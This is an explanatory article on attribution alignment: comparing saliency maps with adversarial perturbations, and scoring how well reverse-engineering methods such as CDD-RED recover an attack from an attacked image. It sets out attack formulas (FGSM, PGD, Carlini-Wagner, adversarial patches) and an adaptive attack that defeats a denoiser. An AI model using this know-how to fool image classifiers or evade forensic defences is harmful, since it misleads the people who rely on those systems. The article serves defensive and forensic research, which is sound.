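# Attribution alignment: do attribution maps and adversarial perturbations point to the regions that drive a model's decision?

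## Adversarial perturbations, attribution maps and three ways to compare them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that an attacker computes to make a model give a wrong output. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to one of the model's class scores. Both link particular pixels to a classifier's decision. Researchers compare them to judge whether a reconstructed attack resembles the real one, to see how well an attack targets what the model relies on, or to test the attribution map itself. Attribution alignment refers more narrowly to agreement between the attribution map of a reconstructed image and that of the real image it estimates, for the same class.

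### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier assigns a class to an image from its pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, three per pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network uses these to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax, the final step, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits of an image $x$ and $F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$ for the probabilities.

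The input gradient is the slope of one of these outputs with respect to each input number, such as how fast the score for "dog" changes as one pixel's red value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 slopes in a single backward pass. The slopes hold only close to the image because the network is not linear. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit rather than the class's probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

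### Attacks and what they limit

An attacker who knows the victim model, the classifier under attack, can follow this gradient towards a wrong answer. The quickest way is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the perturbation

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

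Here $J$ is the loss, which grows as the model does worse on the true label $y$. Every input value for which the loss has a non-zero slope moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. To reach a particular wrong class, the target label, the attacker instead moves the values in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. The method limits the largest change to any one value (the $L_\infty$ norm) but not the number of altered pixels.

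Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps suffice. If the score is $w \cdot x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and the 150,528 inputs above, the score moves by about 10.5, though each value moves by less than one percent of its range. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 made a shallow classifier get 99.9% of the images wrong.

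Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step at a smaller size and, after each step, brings the image back within the allowed range around the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR10, restarting from as many as 100,000 random points around one image. The final losses were very similar, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points would be, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, and some even ran against the gradient at the original image. An image therefore has a great many adversarial perturbations that work about equally well but barely resemble each other, which makes it hard to say where "the" adversarial perturbation lies.

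Carlini and Wagner made the size of the change part of what the attacker minimises. Their best-known attack searches for the $\delta$ that makes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the total size of the change, the sum of its squares. The other term measures how far the target label $t$ trails the best of the other classes, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by a margin $\kappa$. A binary search sets the constant $c$. No single value has a ceiling of its own, provided the result is still a valid image. In a companion attack Carlini and Wagner limited the number of altered pixels instead (the $L_0$ measure), by repeatedly running the first attack and freezing whichever pixels had little effect, until only a small set remained.

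For the same model and image, the pattern of an adversarial perturbation depends on how the attacker limits its size. In a linear model with weights $w$, if the attacker caps the largest change, the best perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is equally strong everywhere. If the attacker minimises total size instead, the best perturbation is proportional to $w$, so it is strong only where the weights are large.

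A patch abandons invisibility. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small part of the image outright and let the pixels there take any value. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and patch contents $z$, the attacked image is

$$x\odot(1-m) + z\odot m,$$

in the notation of Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. Brown and colleagues optimised $z$ over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so that one patch would work in scenes outside the training set. Their printed sticker changed the answer of the classifier VGG16 for a photographed tabletop from "banana", at 97% confidence, to "toaster", at 99%. A patch limits area only, and the experimenter knows exactly where the attacker's influence entered.

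### Three kinds of attribution map

The plain gradient map takes the slopes of a class's logit, ignores their signs, and keeps the largest of the three colour channels $k$ at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial Z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|.$$

Simonyan and colleagues interpret a high value in a gradient map as marking a pixel where a small change moves the class score a lot. This nearly describes a good pixel to attack. FGSM uses the sign of the loss gradient, while the gradient map uses the size of the class-score gradient. The loss gradient combines the gradients of all the class scores, so the two differ, but some agreement between a gradient map and a gradient-based attack still follows from how they are computed.

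A slope is also a poor measure of contribution where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient map gives the input no credit for an output that it wholly produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual image:

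$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the scores over all pixels sum to the difference between the output at the image and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, while the gradient map needs one. The scores also depend on the baseline, so a black pixel measured against a black baseline gets a score of exactly zero, however much the model depends on its being black.

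Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to some visual pattern, and late layers respond to things like object parts. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the slope of the class logit $y^c$ over all $N$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, which gives that map a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

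They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 scores $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$. A cell where they are 1 and 6 scores $0.5 - 1.2 = -0.7$, which is displayed as zero, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class.

For VGG, the grid is 14 by 14, which gives 196 scores for 50,176 pixels, or one per 16-by-16 block. The smooth heatmaps in papers come from interpolating between these scores, so a Grad-CAM map can't show which pixels within a block an attacker changed. Its weights may also be unreliable. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) masked an image with individual feature maps and found a case where the map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the class score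 least.

Attribution methods commonly disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method defines importance through its own choices, such as a baseline or a path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Any result about "the attribution map" is therefore specific to the method, class and choices used.

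### Two scores and their chance levels

The simplest way to compare a map with a region is to keep the part of the map above some threshold and measure how much the two areas overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 4,096 pixels, or 8.2%, of a 224 by 224 image, and the top quarter of the map covers 12,544 pixels. If those 12,544 pixels fell at random, 1,024 of them would land in the patch on average, giving a union of 15,616 pixels and a chance-level IoU of 0.066. Even a map that covers the whole patch has 8,448 pixels outside it, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.33. An IoU of 0.30 is therefore close to the best possible, though it might look weak to a reader who doesn't know the maximum.

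All of these figures depend on the threshold, which varies between papers. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum when they drew boxes around objects. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that IoU also favours maps that fill the whole region. However, a classifier may well decide from part of an object.

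The other common score needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's total that falls inside the region:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} M_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} M_{ij}}.$$

This measure is called the energy-based pointing game in Score-CAM, relevance mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, and the energy ratio in the work of Subramanya and colleagues. A uniform map scores the region's fraction of the image, which is 8.2% here. Subramanya and colleagues measured 76.26% for Grad-CAM on ordinary targeted patches, more than nine times that chance level.

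A few extreme pixels can distort the share. If every pixel has a score of 1 and a single pixel in the patch is raised to 5,000, the share doubles from 8.2% to 16.5%. This happened with real maps in the ImageNet experiments of *Restricting the Flow* (2020), where plain gradient maps scored best for the ResNet-50 network because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. *Restricting the Flow* instead uses the fraction of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a region of $n$ pixels. The chance level is again the region's fraction of the image.

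Random placement is an easy baseline to beat on photographs, because the object tends to be in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that pointing at the centre does well on tests of this kind. Current work sometimes includes a central map as a stricter control. For example, in *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored attribution maps for video classifiers alongside a random map and a fixed central one, using IoU of the top quarter and share.

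### What the comparison is between

Researchers often conflate three comparisons that can give different results for the same image. A simple hypothetical example that helps distinguish them is an FGSM attack on a linear classifier whose weights are nine times as large in the left half of the image as in the right.

**Comparing the map with the perturbation** shows whether the map marks what the attacker changed. In the toy case, the gradient map puts 90% of its total in the left half, while the perturbation is equally strong in both halves. The map is therefore wrong by this comparison, even though it describes the model exactly.

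A perturbation spread over every pixel has no obvious region, so the comparison needs a definition of one. If every altered pixel counts, the region is the whole image and any map scores a share of 100%. Ranking pixels by the size of the change fails for FGSM, where all the changes are equally large. An $L_0$ attack does leave a definite set of pixels. Another option is to multiply each change by the gradient at that pixel, which ranks pixels by effect. But a region defined by the gradient is already partly a gradient map, so a gradient map will match it for that reason alone. Subramanya and colleagues, who ran most of their tests on patches, also tried whole-image perturbations and cautioned that those results do not necessarily show an attribution method to be wrong.

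**Map against map.** This comparison tests whether a reconstructed image gets the same attribution map as the real one. Researchers in the reverse engineering of deceptions (RED), who estimate an attack from the attacked image alone, used it in 2022. Mądry and colleagues' findings make it attractive, since two perturbations can differ at nearly every pixel and still have the same effect on the model. The comparison doesn't require a region to be specified, but its score has to be judged against the overlap expected by chance. If two unrelated maps are each cut to their top quarter of pixels, their IoU is about 0.14 when those pixels fall at random, and higher when both maps are concentrated near the centre.

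A better control is the map of the image before the attack, as the toy classifier shows. Its score is linear, so the gradient is the same for every input, and the map of any reconstruction would match perfectly, even if the reconstruction contained no trace of the attack. In real networks the map does vary with the input, but how much an attack changes it has to be measured, because agreement between maps means little if the attack leaves them unchanged. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Explainability* that a good map should stay the same under harmless noise and change markedly when an attack succeeds.

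A map can be compared with the model's decision by altering the marked pixels and checking whether the output changes. Of the three comparisons, this one bears on faithfulness, meaning how far a map reflects what the model used. Wang and colleagues kept only half of the pixels in each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, as chosen by the map, and recorded how much the class score fell. The average drop was 47.8% with Grad-CAM and 31.5% with their own Score-CAM, where a smaller drop means that the map kept more of what mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this family of tests because an altered photograph is unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the score. Altering the same number of pixels at random gives a baseline but does not remove the objection.

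If the attack is invisible and the experimenter has the original image, they can alter the attacked image more gently by restoring the original values at the marked pixels, then check whether the true label returns. The altered image always stays within a tiny distance of a real photograph. In the toy case, restoring the left half undoes 90% of the change in score and restoring the right half undoes 10%, exactly as expected from the gradient map.

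## Recovering an attack from the attacked image

An investigator who finds a manipulated image usually has neither the original nor the perturbation, only their sum. Reverse engineering of deceptions (RED) means recovering the attack from that image. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem for image classifiers and proposed three ways to score a solution: pixel error, label agreement and attribution alignment. The first two measure how good the reconstructions are without comparing attribution maps.

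### The RED problem

The name comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which funded the study by Gong and colleagues. According to DARPA's *RED* page, the programme covers attacks on machine learning as well as falsified images, video, audio and text that deceive people. It aims to automatically identify an attack's toolchain, the tools and processes that produced it, which may help to identify the attacker. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reported the launch that July and described a second phase that would build databases of toolchains.

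Their version of the problem is narrower. Given an attacked image $x' = x + \delta$ and access to the victim model or a substitute, the task in RED is to estimate the perturbation $\delta$ and infer the attacker's goal, including the true label and the regions that the attack made the model respond to. A detector only has to decide whether someone has attacked the image. A rough measure of how unusual the image looks may be enough for that, while RED has to recover a tiny, very specific pattern almost exactly. A detector can also pass suspicious images on to RED.

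Gong and colleagues trained a denoising network $D$ and used it to make two estimates:

$$x_{\text{RED}} = D(x'), \qquad x'_{\text{RED}} = x' - x_{\text{RED}} + x.$$

The first estimate, $x_{\text{RED}}$, is of the clean image. Subtracting it from the attacked image gives an estimate of the perturbation, $x' - x_{\text{RED}}$. Adding this to the true clean image $x$ gives the second estimate, $x'_{\text{RED}}$, which is a reconstruction of the attacked image. The reconstruction is a way to test the estimated perturbation, which should fool the model in the same way as the real one if it is right. A researcher can compute $x'_{\text{RED}}$ only in training or in a test, because $x$ is not available in a real investigation.

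Rearranging the formula gives $x'_{\text{RED}} - x' = -(x_{\text{RED}} - x)$. The two estimates are therefore wrong by the same amount at every pixel, in opposite directions. Suppose that $D$ removes a fraction $p$ of the perturbation and makes no other mistake. Then

$$x_{\text{RED}} = x + (1-p)\,\delta, \qquad x'_{\text{RED}} = x + p\,\delta,$$

so any part of the attack that $D$ leaves in the clean estimate is missing from the attacked one.

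### Training the denoiser

The simplest approach is to train $D$ to bring its output as close as possible to the clean image, pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| D(x') - x \|_1.$$

This loss treats all pixel errors of the same size alike, although a small remnant of the perturbation can still fool the classifier when random noise of the same size would not. Gong and colleagues therefore added a prediction-alignment loss, which runs the images through a known classifier $\hat f$:

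$$\ell_{\text{PA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat f(x_{\text{RED}}), \hat f(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat f(x'_{\text{RED}}), \hat f(x')\big)\big].$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of class probabilities match. The first term penalises $D$ if it doesn't restore the classifier's original prediction, and the second penalises it if the estimated perturbation doesn't reproduce the wrong prediction. The total loss is $\ell_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{PA}}$ with $\lambda = 0.025$. VGG19 served as $\hat f$ throughout, even for attacks on other models. The full method is called CDD-RED, for class-discriminative denoising.

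Training also used altered copies of the images. Cropping an attacked image crops the clean image and the perturbation in the same way, so the remaining perturbation is intact. Blurring would damage the pattern that $D$ is supposed to find. Gong and colleagues tried five spatial changes like cropping and kept the two that improved both pixel error and label agreement: cropping with padding, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. These changes can alter the classifier's label, for example if a crop cuts off the object or disables the attack. For the prediction-alignment loss, they kept only the altered pairs in which the classifier gave both images the same labels as before the change. Without this filter, the pixel error rose from 13.04 to 15.52, and the estimated perturbation reproduced the wrong label for 75.9% of the test images instead of 80.4%.

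Gong and colleagues ran three attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's) on ImageNet images against five models (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16, VGG19 and InceptionV3). They collected 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations, and used 37,500 of the resulting 45,000 images for training and 7,500 for validation. The test set contained another 28,000 images, made with the same attacks and models. For PGD, the limit on the change to any one pixel value ranged from 1/255 to almost 40/255. The upper end is about 16% of a pixel's range, which a person can usually see as noise, so some of these perturbations were larger than the paper's title suggests.

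### Pixel error and label agreement

Pixel error is the average distance $\|x_{\text{RED}} - x\|_2$ between the clean estimate and the clean image. Clean-label agreement is the share of images for which the victim model gives $x_{\text{RED}}$ the same label as $x$. Attacked-label agreement is the corresponding share for $x'_{\text{RED}}$ and $x'$. Gong and colleagues compared CDD-RED with a denoiser trained on pixel error alone and with Denoised Smoothing, an earlier defence. Denoised Smoothing is also trained to produce a clean estimate that gets the correct label, but its training does not use the label of the attacked estimate.

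| | Denoising only | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (lower is better) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Clean-label agreement | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Attacked-label agreement | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

Pixel error is a poor guide to whether the attack is gone. The denoiser with the smallest pixel error restored the original label for fewer than half of the images, while Denoised Smoothing restored it most often with about twice the error. CDD-RED offers little over Denoised Smoothing to a defender who only wants the right answer. In a mixture of equal parts clean, randomly noisy and attacked images, accuracy rose from 63.1% without denoising to 88.3% with Denoised Smoothing and 89.1% with CDD-RED. CDD-RED's advantage is in the attacked-label row, which concerns the perturbation itself and where it leads by about eight points.

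The prediction-alignment loss accounted for nearly all of the improvement in clean-label agreement over plain denoising. Training on the altered images without this loss ($\lambda = 0$) gave 47.6% agreement, only five points above the plain denoiser.

$D$ was trained on label agreement and then scored on it, so it could have learned to produce images tailored to VGG19 without removing much of the perturbation. The results don't support the simplest form of this concern, because four of the five victim models in the test were not VGG19. Using ResNet50 as the training classifier also gave nearly the same scores, 84.3% and 79.9%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 did much worse, at 57.9% clean-label agreement, which Gong and colleagues attribute to its lower accuracy on ordinary images. Still, the plain denoiser was not trained for label agreement, which partly explains its low score.

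Label agreement is also a coarse measure of reconstruction quality. For example, a denoiser might remove 60% of every perturbation. If 40% of a perturbation is enough to fool the model, the model mislabels the estimates of both the clean and the attacked image, which counts as a failure for the clean image and a success for the attacked one. If the attack needs 70%, the model labels both estimates correctly and the scores are reversed, even though the reconstruction is equally good in both cases.

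Both patterns appear in the study. When Gong and colleagues applied their ImageNet denoisers to PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, plain denoising had 92.6% attacked-label agreement but only 9.9% clean-label agreement. On Wasserstein attacks, which limit how far brightness moves between pixels, CDD-RED had 97.5% clean-label agreement but only 37.5% attacked-label agreement. Partial removal would explain both results, but nobody tested this. In both hypothetical cases, a denoiser that removed 80% of the perturbation would pass on both measures, so the reconstruction can be incomplete even when both scores are high.

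The CIFAR-10 test also allows a rough check of the pixels. Each image has 3,072 values, and the attack can change each by at most 8/255, so the perturbation can't be longer than $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ if pixel values run from 0 to 1. CDD-RED had an average error of 1.52. Its clean estimates were almost as far from the originals as the attacked images could be, even though it restored 71.8% of the labels and reproduced 99.6% of the wrong ones.

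### Restoring the label is not recovering the attack

A much simpler way to recover the true label is to attack the image again with the true label as the target. Gong and colleagues tried this as a control on PGD-attacked images. They gave the second attack the true label, the victim model and the original attack's size limit, none of which an investigator could count on having.

| | Pixel error | Clean-label agreement | Attacked-label agreement |
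|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, limit 10/255 | 22.67 | 82.6% | 7.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps, limit 20/255 | 27.63 | 96.2% | 6.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, limit 20/255 | 27.53 | 99.8% | 4.8% |
| CDD-RED | 11.73 | 83.2% | 97.4% |

The strongest version restored 99.8% of the labels, far more than CDD-RED, but its estimate of the original perturbation reproduced the attacker's label less than 5% of the time when added to the clean image.

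Before any repair, the attacked images were at an average pixel distance of 20.60 from the clean ones. The second attack increased this distance, so the new perturbation mostly added to the old one instead of cancelling it. Reversing the original attack is only one of many changes that will push an image back to its true class, as Mądry and colleagues' results would suggest.

Doing nothing would also score 20.60, a baseline that the main comparison doesn't list. CDD-RED reduced the distance by 43%, so the remaining error was more than half as long as the average perturbation, but attacked-label agreement was 97.4%. A reconstruction can evidently reproduce an attack's effect on the label without closely matching its pixels. Gong and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to check whether the reconstruction also reproduces the attack's effect on the regions that the model responds to.

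### Unseen and adaptive attacks

A forensic tool has to work on attacks that were not in its training data. Gong and colleagues tested CDD-RED on 2,000 images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Some of the attacks targeted two new victim models, AlexNet and an adversarially trained ResNet50. CDD-RED reached 94.6% clean-label and 88.4% attacked-label agreement, better than on the main test set. But plain denoising also reached 84.7% and 85.5%, so these images were easier.

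Feature Attack, which pushes the network's internal features towards those of another image, was a harder test of generalisation. Gong and colleagues included 1,000 examples because such attacks are good at evading detectors. All three denoisers restored the clean label for at least 82% of the images. Plain denoising recovered the attacked label for 27.0%, Denoised Smoothing for 35.8% and CDD-RED for 63.5%. This is the clearest evidence that training on the attacked label helps recover the perturbation itself, beyond any help it gives in recovering the clean image.

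An adaptive attacker knows the denoiser and runs PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, so that the image still fools the model after denoising. With a perturbation limit of 20/255, this attack cut CDD-RED's clean-label agreement to 36.3% and its attacked-label agreement to 57.1%. CDD-RED still did slightly better than the other two denoisers, but recovering the original label for about one image in three is of limited use to an investigator. The pixel error was 12.24, slightly lower than on the main test set, so this measure alone would not have shown the drop in agreement.

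### Identifying the attack and its source

Much of the other RED research studies how someone made the attack, which is closer to DARPA's original aim. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, trained a ResNet50 to sort images into 13 classes, one for untouched images and 12 for different combinations of attack, victim model and settings. "Attribution" in their title refers to tracing an attack to its source, not to attribution maps. The best version distinguished the attack (FGSM or PGD) and the victim (VGG16 or ResNet50) with a mean average precision of 0.907, where 1 is perfect. It had more trouble with weak attacks, and classified as untouched 24% of the images attacked with the smallest FGSM step against VGG16.

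An attack is much easier to identify when the perturbation is known. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) tests a classifier that distinguishes five attacks and clean images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 57.5% with the image alone and 94.2% when it also had the true perturbation. Souri and colleagues then built a network that estimates the perturbation. With the estimate in place of the true perturbation, accuracy was again 94.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, accuracy with the estimate was 85.5%, compared with 59.4% with the image alone and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

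These numbers do not measure how accurate the estimates were. Souri and colleagues trained the estimator partly on the attack classifier's own loss, which rewards any pattern that makes the attack easier to identify, even if it was not in the original perturbation. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, DeepFool, the classifier did better with the estimates (75.3%) than with the true perturbations (64.0%), which suggests that the estimator had added patterns that helped the classifier.

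Souri and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which most other RED studies do not. They identified which of the victim model's filters had unusually large loss gradients under each attack, and then which parts of the image triggered those filters. PGD mainly affected the last layers and DeepFool the earlier ones, and the image regions differed from attack to attack. The study compared the layers and regions only between attacks and did not check whether a recovered image had the same map as the real one, so its maps do not test attribution alignment.

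A crude estimate of the perturbation can be enough to identify the attack. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, compressed the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the result from the image. From the difference, which is mostly fine detail that JPEG discards, a classifier picked the right one of 17 combinations of attack and size limit about 85% of the time, compared with 99.4% when it was given the true perturbation. Accuracy also depends on which attacks the classifier has to tell apart. *PRAT* (2023) reports that its classifier often confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, all of which make very small changes tailored to the individual image.

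Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks*, worked out when recovery is guaranteed. They treat the attacked image as a sum of two parts,

$$x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.$$

The columns of $D_s$ are training images, grouped by class, and the columns of $D_a$ are perturbations computed on those images, grouped by class and attack type. The method looks for coefficients $c_s$ and $c_a$ that reproduce $x'$ with as few groups as possible, and the groups it uses give the class and the attack type. Old perturbations can be combined to approximate a new one because a network with ReLU activations is linear within small regions of the input space. If a training image of the same class falls in the same region as the new image, its gradient can help to build the gradient at the new image.

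Thaker and colleagues proved that the method finds the correct groups, and so the correct class and attack type, if the columns in those groups cover their own subspace densely enough relative to the angle that separates them from all other columns. Images of faces under changing light come close to the structure the method assumes. On a set of 38 people's faces, it identified the right person in 96.3% of attacked images, compared with 24.3% for the undefended network. It was much less accurate at distinguishing the three attack types, at 55.7% on the faces and 51.9% on MNIST, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A follow-up, *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023), extends the approach to CIFAR-10 by replacing the dictionary of training images with an image generator. Thaker and colleagues did not test attribution maps.

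A perturbation also contains information about the model that the attacker used to compute it. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 135 models with seven types of attack. The models covered five architectures and three options each for kernel size (the width of the network's filters), activation function and the share of weights set to zero. They then used a second network to infer these properties from the attack. The results below are for ResNet9 models on CIFAR-10, where the architecture was fixed and guessing would get each remaining property right a third of the time.

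| Attack | From the attacked image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD ($L_\infty$) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Square ($L_\infty$) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, identifying the model from the image alone was hardly more accurate than guessing, while using the true perturbation worked almost every time. Accuracy with the estimated perturbation was about halfway between the two. This tests an estimated perturbation more strictly than label agreement does, because the estimate has to preserve details that do not affect the label. The Square attack uses random search instead of gradients, so even its true perturbation contains little information about the model. Accuracy dropped on attack types missing from the training data, unless they closely resembled one that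 was included. Yao and colleagues, like Nicholson and Emanuele, did not compare attribution maps.

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, studied how much an attack reveals about the attacker. They describe an attacker by three things: beliefs about the model, the changes the attacker can make, and the attacker's goal. For linear models, they proved that an observed attack does not determine these three things. If any two are fixed, some choice of the third makes the same attack optimal. Even if an investigator knew exactly what the attacker believed and could do, the attack would not be enough to identify the goal.

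SHERLOC searches for an attacker whose best attacks match the observed ones. Unlike Gong and colleagues' denoiser, it receives both the clean inputs and the perturbations. On synthetic data with linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often failed to recover the attacker's abilities. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess, its score for abilities fell from 1.00 with two input dimensions to 0.07 with 16. With quadratic models, whose gradients differ from input to input, it recovered the attacker's abilities and goals nearly perfectly. The attacker's beliefs about the model remained hard to recover. At 12 dimensions the score was about 0.5, and raising the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely changed it.

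A wrong guess about the attacker can still be useful. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a linear model defended against the attacker that SHERLOC inferred gained 95% to 97% of the robustness it would have gained from knowing the real one, although the inferred beliefs were barely better than the starting guess. Choi and colleagues tested only linear, logistic and polynomial models and no attribution maps, so their theorem does not apply directly to deep image classifiers, but it is relevant to interpreting a recovered map. Gong and colleagues describe the recovered regions as the ones the adversary focused on, which is a claim about intent. Someone who runs FGSM chooses a loss and a size limit but never picks a region, so a recovered map can match the real one perfectly without showing which regions the attacker meant to target.

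## Attribution alignment between recovered and real images

CDD-RED, Gong and colleagues' denoiser, usually reproduced the attacker's label even when many reconstructed pixels were wrong. Their third score, attribution alignment, compares attribution maps to test whether a reconstruction also matches the real image in the regions the classifier responds to. They interpret close agreement as a sign that the denoiser has recovered the regions the attacker focused on, which is a much stronger claim than that the maps look alike.

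### Two images, two labels, four scores

Gong and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which can produce a map for any class, including classes the model does not predict. $I(x, y)$ denotes the map of image $x$ for label $y$. Each test case has two real images, the clean $x$ and the attacked $x'$, and two labels, the true label $y$ and the target label $y'$, which together give four maps. The denoiser's estimates $x_{\text{RED}}$ and $x'_{\text{RED}}$ give four more, and the IoU of each with the corresponding map of the real image gives four scores.

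| Score | Images compared | Label | What a high value should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{IoU}(x_{\text{RED}}, x, y)$ | Clean estimate and clean image | True | The evidence for the true class is back where it was |
| $\mathrm{IoU}(x_{\text{RED}}, x, y')$ | Clean estimate and clean image | Target | The evidence that the attack added for the wrong class is gone |
| $\mathrm{IoU}(x'_{\text{RED}}, x', y)$ | Attacked estimate and attacked image | True | The estimated perturbation disturbs the true class's evidence as the real one did |
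| $\mathrm{IoU}(x'_{\text{RED}}, x', y')$ | Attacked estimate and attacked image | Target | The estimated perturbation makes the same regions support the wrong class |

The measure is based on the idea that a perturbation too small to see can still shift the maps for both labels a good deal. An accurate denoiser should therefore remove the shift from the clean estimate and reproduce it in the attacked one. Scores for the clean estimate test whether the denoiser erased the attack's effect, while those for the attacked estimate test whether it captured what Gong and colleagues call the adversarial intent. The target label's map matters most for the attacked estimate because it shows which parts of the image supported the model's wrong answer.

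The target-label map of a clean image may be faint or blank, because a photograph of a bird contains little evidence for "shower curtain" and Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero. The IoU of two blank maps is 0/0. Scaling each map by its own maximum avoids this but makes a trace of evidence look as bright as strong evidence. Gong and colleagues divided the maps they printed by the largest value under each method, but they do not say what scaling they used for the IoU scores.

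### From heat map to score

A small example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose that a Grad-CAM map has only 16 cells. Let $R$ be the map of the real attacked image for the target label, and $E$ the map of its estimate, each divided by its own maximum:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.1&0.0\\0.2&0.9&0.6&0.1\\0.1&1.0&0.7&0.2\\0.0&0.3&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
E=\begin{pmatrix}0.0&0.1&0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.6&1.0&0.3\\0.1&0.7&0.9&0.2\\0.0&0.2&0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

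The overlap between the two maps is the number of cells at or above some fraction of the maximum in both maps, divided by the number at or above that threshold in at least one of them.

| Threshold | Cells kept in $R$ | Cells kept in $E$ | Shared | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |

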